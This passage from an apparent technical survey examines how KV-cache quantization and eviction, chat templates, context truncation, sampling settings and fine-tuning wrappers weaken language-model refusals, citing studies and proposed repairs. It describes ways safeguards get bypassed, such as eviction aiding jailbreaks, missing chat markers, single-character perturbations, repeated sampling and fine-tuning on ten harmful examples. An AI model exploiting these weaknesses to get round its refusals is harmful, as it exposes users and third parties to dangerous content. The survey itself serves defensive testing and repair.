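- Outlier-crushes-safety: refusals depend on narrow channels, and the wide ones make the steps too coarse for them. PCR is high, and finer scales help.
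- Outlier-as-safety: refusals depend on the wide channels themselves. PCR is low, and finer scales do little.
- Multi-layer dilution: many layers each contribute some of the damage, so repairing one of them isn't enough.

None of the 11 models had a PCR below 50%, so none is a clear example of the second type. Qwen-2.5-7B comes closest in behaviour.

The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model and has four steps:

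1. Round one layer at a time and measure the flips on at least 50 prompts.
2. Count the layers in which more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals flip.
3. Compute PCR at the critical layer with 20 prompts, or more if there are few flips.
4. Choose the repair. A low PCR calls for keeping the critical layers at 16 bits, and a high PCR with few affected layers calls for grouped scales. The other cases call for a combination.

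The next table shows ConditionalFlip on AdvBench before and after the chosen repair, for models in which the loss was large enough to measure:

| Model | Bits | Repair | Extra cache memory | Before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 46.2 | 2.5 |
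| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 15.2 | 7.3 |

Choosing the right repair matters. Grouped scales left Qwen's ConditionalFlip at 88.2%, and keeping Gemma's first two layers at 16 bits left Gemma's at 79.2%.

The selection rules are looser than the table suggests, though. Mistral-7B has a PCR of 77% and 12 affected layers, which calls for a combined repair under the stated rule, but the paper treats it as an exception and uses grouped scales alone. OLMo-2-7B is a fairer test because the researchers did not use it to develop the method. The protocol selected grouped scales, which lowered the flip rate on 200 AdvBench requests from 58% to zero. The usual 20 calibration prompts had produced no flips for this model, so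 the researchers had to use their full set of 63.

PCR is also a weak predictor of how much a repair will help. KIVI, a cache quantizer with per-channel scales for keys, reduced Gemma's ConditionalFlip at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%. DeepSeek-7B has a PCR of 87.5%, but KIVI reduced its ConditionalFlip only from 85.3% to 66.4%.

### 8-bit floating-point caches in vLLM

Few operators run a 2-bit cache. The usual choice in vLLM is FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The gaps between the values it can represent grow with the size of the number, so a channel with a wide range of values doesn't erase the detail in a channel with a narrow range. Of the two FP8 versions, fp8_e5m2 covers a wider range than fp8_e4m3 but rounds more coarsely. Between 1 and 2, its values are 0.25 apart, compared with 0.125 for fp8_e4m3.

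Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests. The model refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 69 with fp8_e5m2 (a ConditionalFlip of 30.3%) and 93 with fp8_e4m3 (7.1%). The e5m2 result is too large to be chance, because 30 responses changed from refusal to compliance and none changed the other way. For e4m3, seven changed to compliance and one to refusal, and an exact McNemar test on those eight gives p = 0.07.

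An independent researcher's report found no significant loss with e4m3. Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, compared 16-bit and FP8 caches in vLLM on about 1,000 prompts per model, with everything else held fixed:

| Model | Change in safety score (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −3.1 | 0.31 |

The two Llama models met the report's standard for equivalence, a margin of 3 points either way, and Qwen just missed it. In the Llama models, the effect of FP8 did not grow significantly with longer prompts or larger batches. In five-turn conversations, six outcomes in 100 changed for the smaller Llama, five of them towards unsafe replies, and none changed for the larger.

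The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kadadekar did not test e5m2, which caused most of the damage in the other study. Kadadekar's safety score also averages refusals with tests of social bias and truthfulness, which could hide a change in refusals. On the 100 AdvBench requests in the set, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6 points lower with FP8, the same drop that Xu and colleagues measured in a larger model from the same family. Neither sample is big enough to establish a loss of that size, but the two similar drops justify a larger test.

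Kadadekar's tests used prompts with at most 2,048 tokens of padding, but operators often turn on FP8 to fit much longer conversations. Kübler and colleagues found a serious fault at that length on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. The hardware lost precision when adding up very long sums, so accuracy at finding a fact in a 128,000-token text fell from 91% with a 16-bit cache to 13% with FP8. A correction in vLLM's attention code brought it back to 89%. Kübler's team measured accuracy, not refusals, but a model that can't find a fact in a long text may also miss an instruction at the start of it. The fault can't explain the losses in Qwen-2.5-7B, which occurred with short prompts on an older type of GPU.

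### Whether the cache is compressed by default

Cache quantization is better described as widely available in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang than as "a production default", the phrase used in the conference abstract of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. vLLM's documentation contradicts the abstract. According to its page *Quantized KV Cache*, the "auto" setting stores the cache in the model's own data type, usually 16 bits, and an operator has to select FP8 explicitly. SGLang's documentation page *DeepSeek V3 2* likewise presents FP8 as a value of a command-line option, and Kadadekar describes the same kind of option in TensorRT-LLM and in TGI, Hugging Face's own server.

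At least one model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, is an exception. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, the default configuration uses a custom FP8 cache, and an operator who wants a 16-bit cache has to request it. Refusal tests run on that model with vLLM's default settings therefore use a compressed cache.

When an operator turns on FP8, vLLM sets every scale to 1.0 by default, so it rounds each number to the nearest FP8 value without rescaling it first. It can also estimate scales from random tokens, but its documentation recommends calibrating on a dataset with LLM Compressor. LLM Compressor also allows a separate scale for each attention head (a block of channels that a layer processes together), the closest vLLM equivalent to grouped scales. The documentation's example calibrates on 512 conversations from UltraChat, so refusals probably have as little influence on the scales as they do in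 weight quantization.

vLLM also lets an operator exclude layers by number. Someone serving Qwen-2.5-7B could use this to keep the first two layers at 16 bits, the repair that worked at 4 bits, though its benefit with FP8 would need its own test.

### Dropping entries from the cache

Eviction saves memory by deleting entries instead of rounding them. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the last few tokens of the prompt attend to.

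Average scores do not show the risk of deleting cache entries. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that some methods preserve 96% to 99% of a model's score on long-text benchmarks while keeping only a quarter of the entries, but fail abruptly when the answer is in a deleted passage. An instruction in a system prompt faces a similar risk, since it may appear only once and long before the question.

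*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested how compressing system prompts affects Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt had an instruction to keep the prompt secret and a task instruction, such as a rule about the format of the reply. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, then asked the model either to do the task or to repeat its instructions. When the secrecy instruction came first, the models mostly kept doing the task under heavy compression but began to reveal their instructions. At the most extreme settings they revealed less again, because too little of the text was left to repeat. When the order was reversed, the models instead became worse at following the task instruction.

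Part of the cause is uneven deletion. If a system prompt has 40 tokens of secrecy instruction followed by 60 tokens of task, and StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 46, the task keeps 46 of its 60 tokens but the secrecy instruction keeps only 4 of its 40. The researchers' remedy, fair eviction, deletes the same share of each part, which here would leave 20 tokens of the secrecy instruction and 30 of the task. They scored it by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. StreamingLLM improved by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen, but H2O improved by no more than 0.02. Protecting hand-picked key words in the secrecy instruction from deletion also helped. Both remedies require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends, and the study did not test eviction during a conversation.

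Deleting the markers that the chat template inserts can do broader damage. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026), methods that were free to delete any token reached at most 12% of the full cache's score, largely because they deleted the markers around instructions and questions. Protecting the beginning and end of the prompt restored much of the quality.

Refusals trained into the weights seem to survive eviction better than instructions in the system prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, put 2,048 tokens of filler between a system prompt and a harmful request, then kept only the first 4 tokens and the last 30% of the cache. Most of the system prompt was gone, but the request itself remained. The refusal rate of Qwen2.5-3B on 200 requests depended on who was counting:

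| Judge | Full cache (%) | After eviction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| HarmBench classifier | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Second language model | 95.0 | 95.5 |

A human annotator sided with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the classifier and the phrase search disagreed. The model was still declining, but without the stock phrases. An operator who monitors refusals by keyword would have seen a false drop in refusals of 17.5 points. The gap disappeared without the filler, and also with SnapKV. On a different set of requests, from the official HarmBench collection, the classifier recorded a small but real drop in refusals, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

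The gap was even larger for Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate fell from 96% to 39% by phrase search but stayed at 100% by the classifier. This result deserves more caution because the classifier detects harmful content, so it may count meaningless text as a refusal, and the human check covered only Qwen.

*AnchorKV* (2026) argues that eviction can help jailbreaks by deleting the words that would have triggered a refusal. Eviction keeps the elaborate story around the harmful request because the story attracts most of the attention. The paper reports that SnapKV raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 44.0% to 50.6% and of another from 29.9% to 63.2%. It proposes adding a safety term to the score used to choose which tokens to keep.

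Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, tested several kinds of jailbreak on four model families and found that the same deletion can defeat an attack. Attacks that use optimised strings of characters or encoded text often failed because the deletion also removed the meaning of the harmful request. Both accounts could be right if deletion helps an attack when enough of the request survives for the model to answer it but too little for the model to recognise it as harmful, and defeats the attack when even less survives.

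Ma and colleagues found the opposite effect with merging, which combines several cache entries into one instead of deleting them. Aggressive merging in the early layers disabled some attention heads, and jailbreaks written by people then succeeded more often. Their alternative, Safe-CAM, adjusts the merging separately for each head, and in their experiments it reduced the attack success rate to zero.

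## Chat templates, context limits and sampling settings

Cache compression damages a prompt after the model has read it. The server can also change the prompt earlier, when it converts the conversation to tokens and cuts whatever exceeds the context limit. Its sampling settings then affect which reply the user gets. None of this changes the weights, so comparing two model files won't reveal a mistake.

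### From messages to tokens

Suppose a recipe website sends the system message "Only discuss cooking" and a visitor asks "How long do I boil an egg?" Many open models use ChatML, a format that OpenAI published. A ChatML template turns these two messages into one sequence: a start marker, the word "system", the website's instruction, an end marker, a start marker, the word "user", the visitor's question, an end marker, a start marker and the word "assistant". If b and e are the start and end markers, r is a role name and m is a message, the sequence is

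b r₁ m₁ e b r₂ m₂ e b r₃

The formatted prompt ends after the third role name, so the most likely continuation is the assistant's reply, because the model's chat training used this arrangement of markers throughout.

Templates can also add text. Llama 3.2's template writes the current date into the system message, so the same question produces different tokens on different days. Kaya fixed the date for the experiments in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* to keep the runs comparable.

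### Which template the server uses

Developers usually publish the template with the tokenizer's configuration, and GGUF converters copy it into the file's metadata. Ollama has a third place for it, the Modelfile, a short recipe that can set a model's template, default system prompt and sampling values. The programs choose among these sources in different ways:

| Program | First choice | Otherwise | If there is neither |
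| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | A template that the operator names at launch | The tokenizer's configuration | Every chat request fails |
| llama-cli, llama.cpp's command-line program | A template that the user names at launch | The GGUF metadata | The program continues the user's text without a chat format |
| Ollama | The Modelfile | The built-in template that most resembles the one in the GGUF metadata | The text goes to the model without markers |

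The failure in vLLM is inconvenient but safe, because the operator notices it at once. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* states that a template is required, and *OpenAI Compatible Server*, from the documentation for a modified version called nm-vllm, describes the error. This strictness is fairly new. Hugging Face's Transformers library supplied a default template for models that had none until version 4.44, according to vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server*.

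In llama.cpp it is easier to use the wrong format without noticing. Debian's *llama-cli*, the manual page for an August 2025 version, lists 39 built-in formats, including five for Mistral models and four for Llama 2. By default, the program used one of these formats, and it ran the developer's own template code only if the user set an extra option. llama.cpp's server uses ChatML when a model file has no template, whether or not the model was trained on that format.

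Overriding the developer's template can cause problems, even when the server's maintainers recommend it. The forum question *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* concerns a template that vLLM's guide recommended for Google's Gemma 4. With that template, vLLM 0.20.0 left out the model's reasoning when the model called tools. Removing the override fixed the problem.

### Wrong and missing templates

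Developers at EURECOM, a French engineering school, let Ollama build the prompts for their chatbot and later found that Ollama was using the wrong format for Mistral models. The chatbot still answered, as is typical with this kind of mistake, because a model can usually make sense of a prompt in an unfamiliar format. The operator may therefore see only slightly odd replies.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, measured what such mistakes do to refusals. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to several models, first with the correct template, then with another model's template and finally with no markers at all. The table gives the percentage of replies that a guard model rated harmful:

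| Format | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct template | 3.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna's template | (its own) | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| ChatML | 37.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| No markers | 40.4 | 55.6 | 12.7 | 50.0 |

Leaving out the markers did far more harm than using the wrong ones, except in Vicuna. A likely reason is that any chat format still marks the text as a conversation, whereas bare text resembles the documents the model learned to continue before its safety training. Mistral even gave fewer harmful replies with the wrong template, but this may only mean that its replies got worse overall. The study did not check whether harmless requests still received good answers.

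The result here also depends on the judge. Without markers, 90.6% of Vicuna's replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but the guard model rated only 40.4% of them harmful. Many of the others were probably off topic.

Jiang and colleagues designed these tests as attacks. An outsider usually can't remove the markers on someone else's server, because the server adds them, but an operator who loses the template removes them by accident. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

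*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that even one extra space at the end of a template could be enough to get around a model's refusals. Only five of the eight open models it studied came with a template on Hugging Face, so anyone running the other three had to reconstruct the format, including the spaces.

### System prompts that never reach the model

A chat template prints only the roles its code handles. If it has no line for system messages, a website's instruction to discuss only cooking disappears from the prompt, and the server may report no error. Some templates instead stop with an error. Others paste the instruction into the first user message, where it looks like something the user wrote.

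The server can discard a client's system prompt before the chat template runs. Treat and Van Bortel's *server*, a 2024 code change to the desktop program GPT4All, made its server use the system prompt from the program's settings and ignore any that a client sent. The changelog recorded this deliberate change, but an application developer who had not read it could have sent safety instructions with every request without the model ever receiving them.

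Many templates use the developer's default system prompt only when the conversation has no system message, and Ollama treats the default in a Modelfile the same way. A builder who sends the system message "Only discuss cooking" therefore replaces the default instead of adding to it. Any safety instruction in the default is lost, and the builder may never have known it was there. To see what the model receives, the builder has to look at the rendered prompt.

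### Chat formats in low-bit builds

In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) argue that even a correct template may have less influence on a coarsely quantized model. They tested GGUF builds by writing the beginning of a compliant reply into the assistant's turn. According to Kaya's summary, the failures at 2 bits occurred mostly in the smallest models. This fits Kadadekar's audit, in which the Q2_K builds lost far more refusals than the Q4_K_M ones.

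Small models at 2 bits lose many other abilities, so their failures can't show that rounding damages the chat format in particular. A better test would run every build with both the correct template and a wrong one, then check whether the gap between the results changes with the number of bits. At 4 bits, a very short forced start can reveal a difference. When Kaya forced only two tokens of a compliant reply instead of eight, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.8 points more often than the original.

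### When a conversation outgrows the context limit

The context limit is the largest number of tokens the server will hold for one conversation. It is often far below what the model can handle, because a longer context needs a larger KV cache. According to Ollama's page on context length, the default depends on the graphics card's memory: 4k tokens below 24 GiB, 32k from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k above that. The Ollama FAQ still gives 4,096 tokens regardless of memory. Both pages give the same default for most laptops, which is about 3,000 English words, including the system prompt and the reply.

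Accounts conflict on what Ollama does at the context limit. According to FAUN.dev's online course *Local AI Engineering with Ollama*, it drops the oldest messages and preserves system messages where it can. But in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user complains that Ollama is cutting off the instructions. The source code of version 0.5.13 and the user's log show how both can be right.

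When a long chat made of short messages exceeds the context limit, Ollama drops the oldest messages but keeps the system prompt. Its code starts from the newest message and adds older ones one at a time, stopping before the rendered prompt exceeds the limit. At each step it also includes every system message that comes before the one it is adding. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens, the system prompt is 300, the new question is 200 and there are four earlier messages of 1,200 each. Two earlier messages bring the total to 2,900 and a third would bring it to 4,100, so the model gets the system prompt, the last two earlier messages and the new question.

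A single long message can cause the system prompt to be dropped. Suppose the user opens the conversation by pasting in a 4,000-token document. The next older message is the system prompt. The function protects only system messages that come before the one it is adding, so it treats the system prompt as ordinary history. The total of 4,300 tokens exceeds the limit, so the function drops the system prompt and sends the document alone. Nothing else goes wrong, and the only trace is a log entry that Ollama hides by default.

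If the user pastes the same document later in the conversation, the function keeps the system prompt and the total is again 4,300 tokens. Another part of Ollama then shortens the prompt without regard to message boundaries. A user's log from version 0.12.5 shows a prompt being cut from 4,339 tokens to 4,096, with four tokens kept from the start. Ollama apparently deletes the tokens right after those four, where the system prompt usually is. In the example, it would delete about 200 of the system prompt's 300 tokens.

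That user had set the limit to 8,192 in RagFlow, the application calling Ollama, but Ollama was still running with 4,096. Apparently RagFlow never passed the setting on. An operator can check the current limit with `ollama ps`.

llama.cpp leaves more of this to the user. When context shifting is on, llama-cli makes room in a full context by deleting old tokens, and its `--keep` option sets how many tokens from the start to protect. Debian's manual gives a default of 0, so the system prompt is among the first things to go. A value of −1 protects the whole initial prompt.

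vLLM doesn't shorten a prompt unless someone asks it to. The setting for this is empty by default, as vLLM's documentation shows, and a request that is too long for the model gets an error instead of a reply. This is safer for the system prompt, since nobody receives an answer that was produced without it. The application then has to decide what to cut, and applications differ as well:

- kani's *Build the Chat Prompt*, the documentation of a programming library, describes a default that always keeps the system prompt and fills the remaining space with the latest messages.
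- EURECOM's developers gave the system prompt first priority, then the last user message, then the history.
- Code from a chat interface on Hugging Face renders the whole prompt and keeps only the last so many words, so it cuts the system prompt first.

Truncation removes rules that the application added, such as an instruction not to discuss self-harm with children or not to reveal a customer's data, but leaves the refusals that a developer trained into the weights. Both the rules and the refusals would work in a test whose prompts are too short to be truncated.

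### How temperature and top-p affect a refusal

A model gives each possible next token a score z. The server turns the scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the likeliest token more strongly, and at 0 the server always picks it. If a refusal has a 95% chance at a temperature of 1, as in the earlier example, the odds against compliance are 19 to 1. At 0.7 they rise to 19^(1/0.7), about 67 to 1, and the chance of compliance falls to 1.5%. At 1.5 it is about 12%.

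Top-p removes unlikely tokens. The server ranks the tokens by probability and keeps only as many as it needs to reach a total of p. With top-p at 0.9, a refusal with 95% probability is enough to reach the total, so the compliant opening can never occur. If the refusal has only 85%, the server has to keep the compliant opening as well. Top-p therefore does much less to preserve borderline refusals than highly probable ones.

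When a request doesn't specify sampling settings, the defaults depend on the program. vLLM uses the developer's recommended settings if the model's repository includes a file of them, unless the operator turns this off. Without such a file, it samples at a temperature of 1 and doesn't filter out any tokens. Debian's manual for llama-cli lists a default temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and two other filters, one of which removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token. llama-cli applies the temperature last, so raising it can't bring back a token that a filter has removed.

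The same weights and prompt can therefore behave differently in the two programs. If the model assigns a 95% probability to a refusal, it would start to comply in 5% of replies under vLLM's fallback settings and in none under llama-cli's defaults. If the probability is 85%, the figures would be 15% and about 10%.

### Refusals that change from one run to the next

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) recounts that Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing just one sampling setting, the temperature, could defeat refusals. The harmfulness test in *Q-resafe* follows the same idea and generates 49 replies to each request, each with different settings.

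The effect of temperature on safety varies with the model and the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher one always made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral-based ones. In one example from *Q-resafe*, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, a higher temperature made plain harmful requests succeed more often, but usually made them succeed less often if the attacker had also randomly scrambled the prompt.

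Prasad and Pal (2026) ran the largest study of temperature and quantization together, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected about 322,000 replies, 2,000 for each of 161 configurations, and a panel of six models judged them. At 4 bits, harmful requests succeeded no more often than before quantization in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

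Temperature mostly affected consistency. In vulnerable models, up to 53% of decisions were unstable at a temperature of 1, even where the average success rate had barely changed. Rounding and temperature did not generally reinforce each other. Their interaction index, which is positive when the combined damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. A tester can therefore probably study them separately, at least for these two quantizers.

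An average can hide this instability. For example, a model given ten harmful requests might always answer two and always refuse eight at temperature 0, but answer each of the ten a fifth of the time at temperature 1. The compliance rate is 20% in both cases, but someone who sends each request five times gets an answer to two of them at temperature 0 and, on average, to almost seven at temperature 1.

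Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He ran four models of 7 to 12 billion weights in vLLM on 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling) at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds:

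| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

The first row should be all zeros, because at temperature 0 the server always picks the likeliest token and the seed has no effect. But Llama gave identical text in all five runs for only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen2.5 for only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that the GPU's arithmetic varied slightly while it processed requests in batches. The server software seems to matter, since Kaya repeated 100 replies from each of two models in mlx-lm and got exactly the same text every time. The judge also caused at least nine of Qwen2.5's 81 changes, because it gave different labels to identical replies for nine requests.

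Not all of the instability is dangerous. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% falling below Larsen's consistency threshold. None of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below it. Many changes were also between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests whose outcome changed at any point across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

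The remaining changes still matter because users can regenerate replies. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. Larsen estimates that for half of those combinations, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average. This count excludes most requests that a model answers less than once in 20 tries, so users who keep trying could get full compliance in more combinations.

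Testing with one reply per request works at temperature 0, where a single Llama reply matched the majority of the five seeds 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single reply matched 90.3% of the time, and taking the majority of three replies raised this only to 94.8%. To learn what users will see, a tester has to run the build at the server's actual settings and collect several replies to each request.

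## Fine-tuning wrappers and LoRA adapters

People rarely think about refusals when they fine-tune a model, but the training alters the weights that produce them. A company that trains a model on its support tickets, for example, wants better answers about its products and may never send the fine-tuned model a harmful request. Most people fine-tune through a wrapper, a library that reduces the procedure to a few lines of code and supplies a default for every setting the user leaves out.

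### What an adapter changes

A LoRA adapter's two thin matrices, B and A, turn a frozen weight matrix W into

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original model unchanged. α sets the strength of the change. At rank 16, an α of 16 adds BA unscaled, and an α of 32 doubles it.

An adapter can weaken refusals even though it is much smaller than the matrix it changes. Its rank limits only the number of independent directions in the change, and refusals depend on few of them. If u is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, then replacing W with W − uuᵀW removes that direction from the layer's output. This change has rank 1, so a rank-16 adapter can represent it. Training on harmless data isn't meant to make this change, but the low rank doesn't prevent it.

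### Folding an adapter into a 4-bit build

QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of frozen 4-bit weights, uses about a quarter of ordinary LoRA's memory and is slightly less accurate, according to Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide*.

The fine-tuner can publish the adapter as a separate file. To make a single GGUF build, though, publishers usually add the adapter to the weights and then round the sum. Suppose an original weight is 0.13 and the rounding step is 0.10. QLoRA reads the weight back as 0.10 and learns an adapter value of 0.04, so the model in training used 0.14. The published model may use something else:

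| What the publisher does | Weight in use |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the adapter separate | 0.14 |
| Adds it to the 4-bit weight and rounds again | 0.10 |
| Adds it to the original 16-bit weight and rounds again | 0.20 |

The second method erases the adapter's change to this weight, and the third overshoots it. Many such errors cancel out across a layer, but Kaya's experiments showed that the remainder can shift the refusal rate by several points. A refusal test on the separate adapter therefore doesn't cover the GGUF build.

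*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes moving the adapters of quantized models back towards weight changes that preserve safety training. This is similar to Safe LoRA, described below.

### What the wrappers do by default

Hugging Face maintains TRL, a training library, and PEFT, which supplies the adapters. The table sets the defaults of TRL 1.12.0, from Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, beside the settings that Unsloth recommends for its own library:

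| Setting | TRL default | Unsloth's recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights trained | All of them, unless the user asks for an adapter | Adapters of rank 16 or 32 on all major layers |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Examples per update | 8 per GPU | 16 |
| Tokens that count in the loss | The whole conversation for chat data, only the reply for data split into prompts and completions | Only the reply, which the user has to switch on |

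Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory, two other popular wrappers, usually take such settings from a configuration file. Many of their users start from an example file, so its settings are in effect their defaults.

The learning rate scales every update to the weights. TRL's documentation suggests raising it to about 0.0001 for adapters, but users have to make that change themselves. Recommended values vary widely. IBM's *Parameters for tuning foundation models* gives a starting value of 0.00001 for LoRA, a twentieth of Unsloth's value, with 5 to 10 epochs.

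The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens included in training, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. TRL's default includes the user's tokens, so if a chat example has a 30-token question and a 10-token reply, three-quarters of the terms come from the question, and the model also learns to write the user's part.

TRL applies the model's chat template to chat data and has no separate setting for a system prompt. Training uses whatever system message the data contains, or the template's default if there is none. TRL also cuts off each example after 1,024 tokens. If a fine-tuner adds a refusal example with a 900-token system prompt and a 150-token request, TRL removes the entire refusal.

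Neither TRL's trainer nor Unsloth's standard configuration mixes safety examples into the user's data. TRL runs an evaluation only if the user turns it on and supplies the data. During training it logs figures such as the loss and the share of tokens predicted correctly, which can all improve while the model stops refusing harmful requests.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful replies on average, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recounts.

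Qi's team also removed refusals deliberately, by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment and found that the share of AdvBench requests Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals much less, but it affects people who don't intend to remove them.

The first experiments with harmless data had a weakness. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeated the Alpaca experiment and found that the training had not made Llama-2 any better at following instructions, so nobody would have a reason to deploy the resulting model. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 20.3% to 33.4%, but its rate of answering harmful requests also rose, from 2.75% to 11.0%. Those requests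 came from DirectHarm4, a set of 400 that Lyu's team wrote because AdvBench missed much of the damage. The same fine-tuned model answered only 0.3% of the AdvBench requests.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the training procedure. The researchers trained 4-bit LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, with five random seeds per combination, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every combination. Retraining on the same questions, with the human-written answers replaced by Llama's own, weakened safety far less. This suggests that the unfamiliar content matters more than the adapter or the quantization.

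The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, which had no safety training, so there is some doubt about which versions the researchers tested. If they tested the base versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. That would also explain why Llama's own answers changed so little.

The paper also cites He and colleagues (2024), who found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation tended to do the most damage.

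More recent results are mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used TRL to train LoRA adapters on four tasks with checkable answers. They kept the version of each model with the best task accuracy, as a practitioner would, and put 1,840 harmful questions to it. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 3, a guard model, rated harmful:

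| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Most changes in the Llama models and Qwen3-8B are under three points, and Qwen3-4B usually became safer. The two large increases, for the Qwen models fine-tuned on ARC, are probably scoring errors. ARC's answers are single letters, and after fine-tuning the models answered harmful questions with single letters too. Llama Guard rated many of those replies unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request.

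### How much of the damage comes from poor settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that badly chosen settings cause most of the damage. They fine-tuned all the weights of several models and varied the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that each model answered. The last column is for a method that averages the weights during training.

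| Model and data | Usual settings | Best settings | Averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Phi-3 (3B), Dolly | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 |

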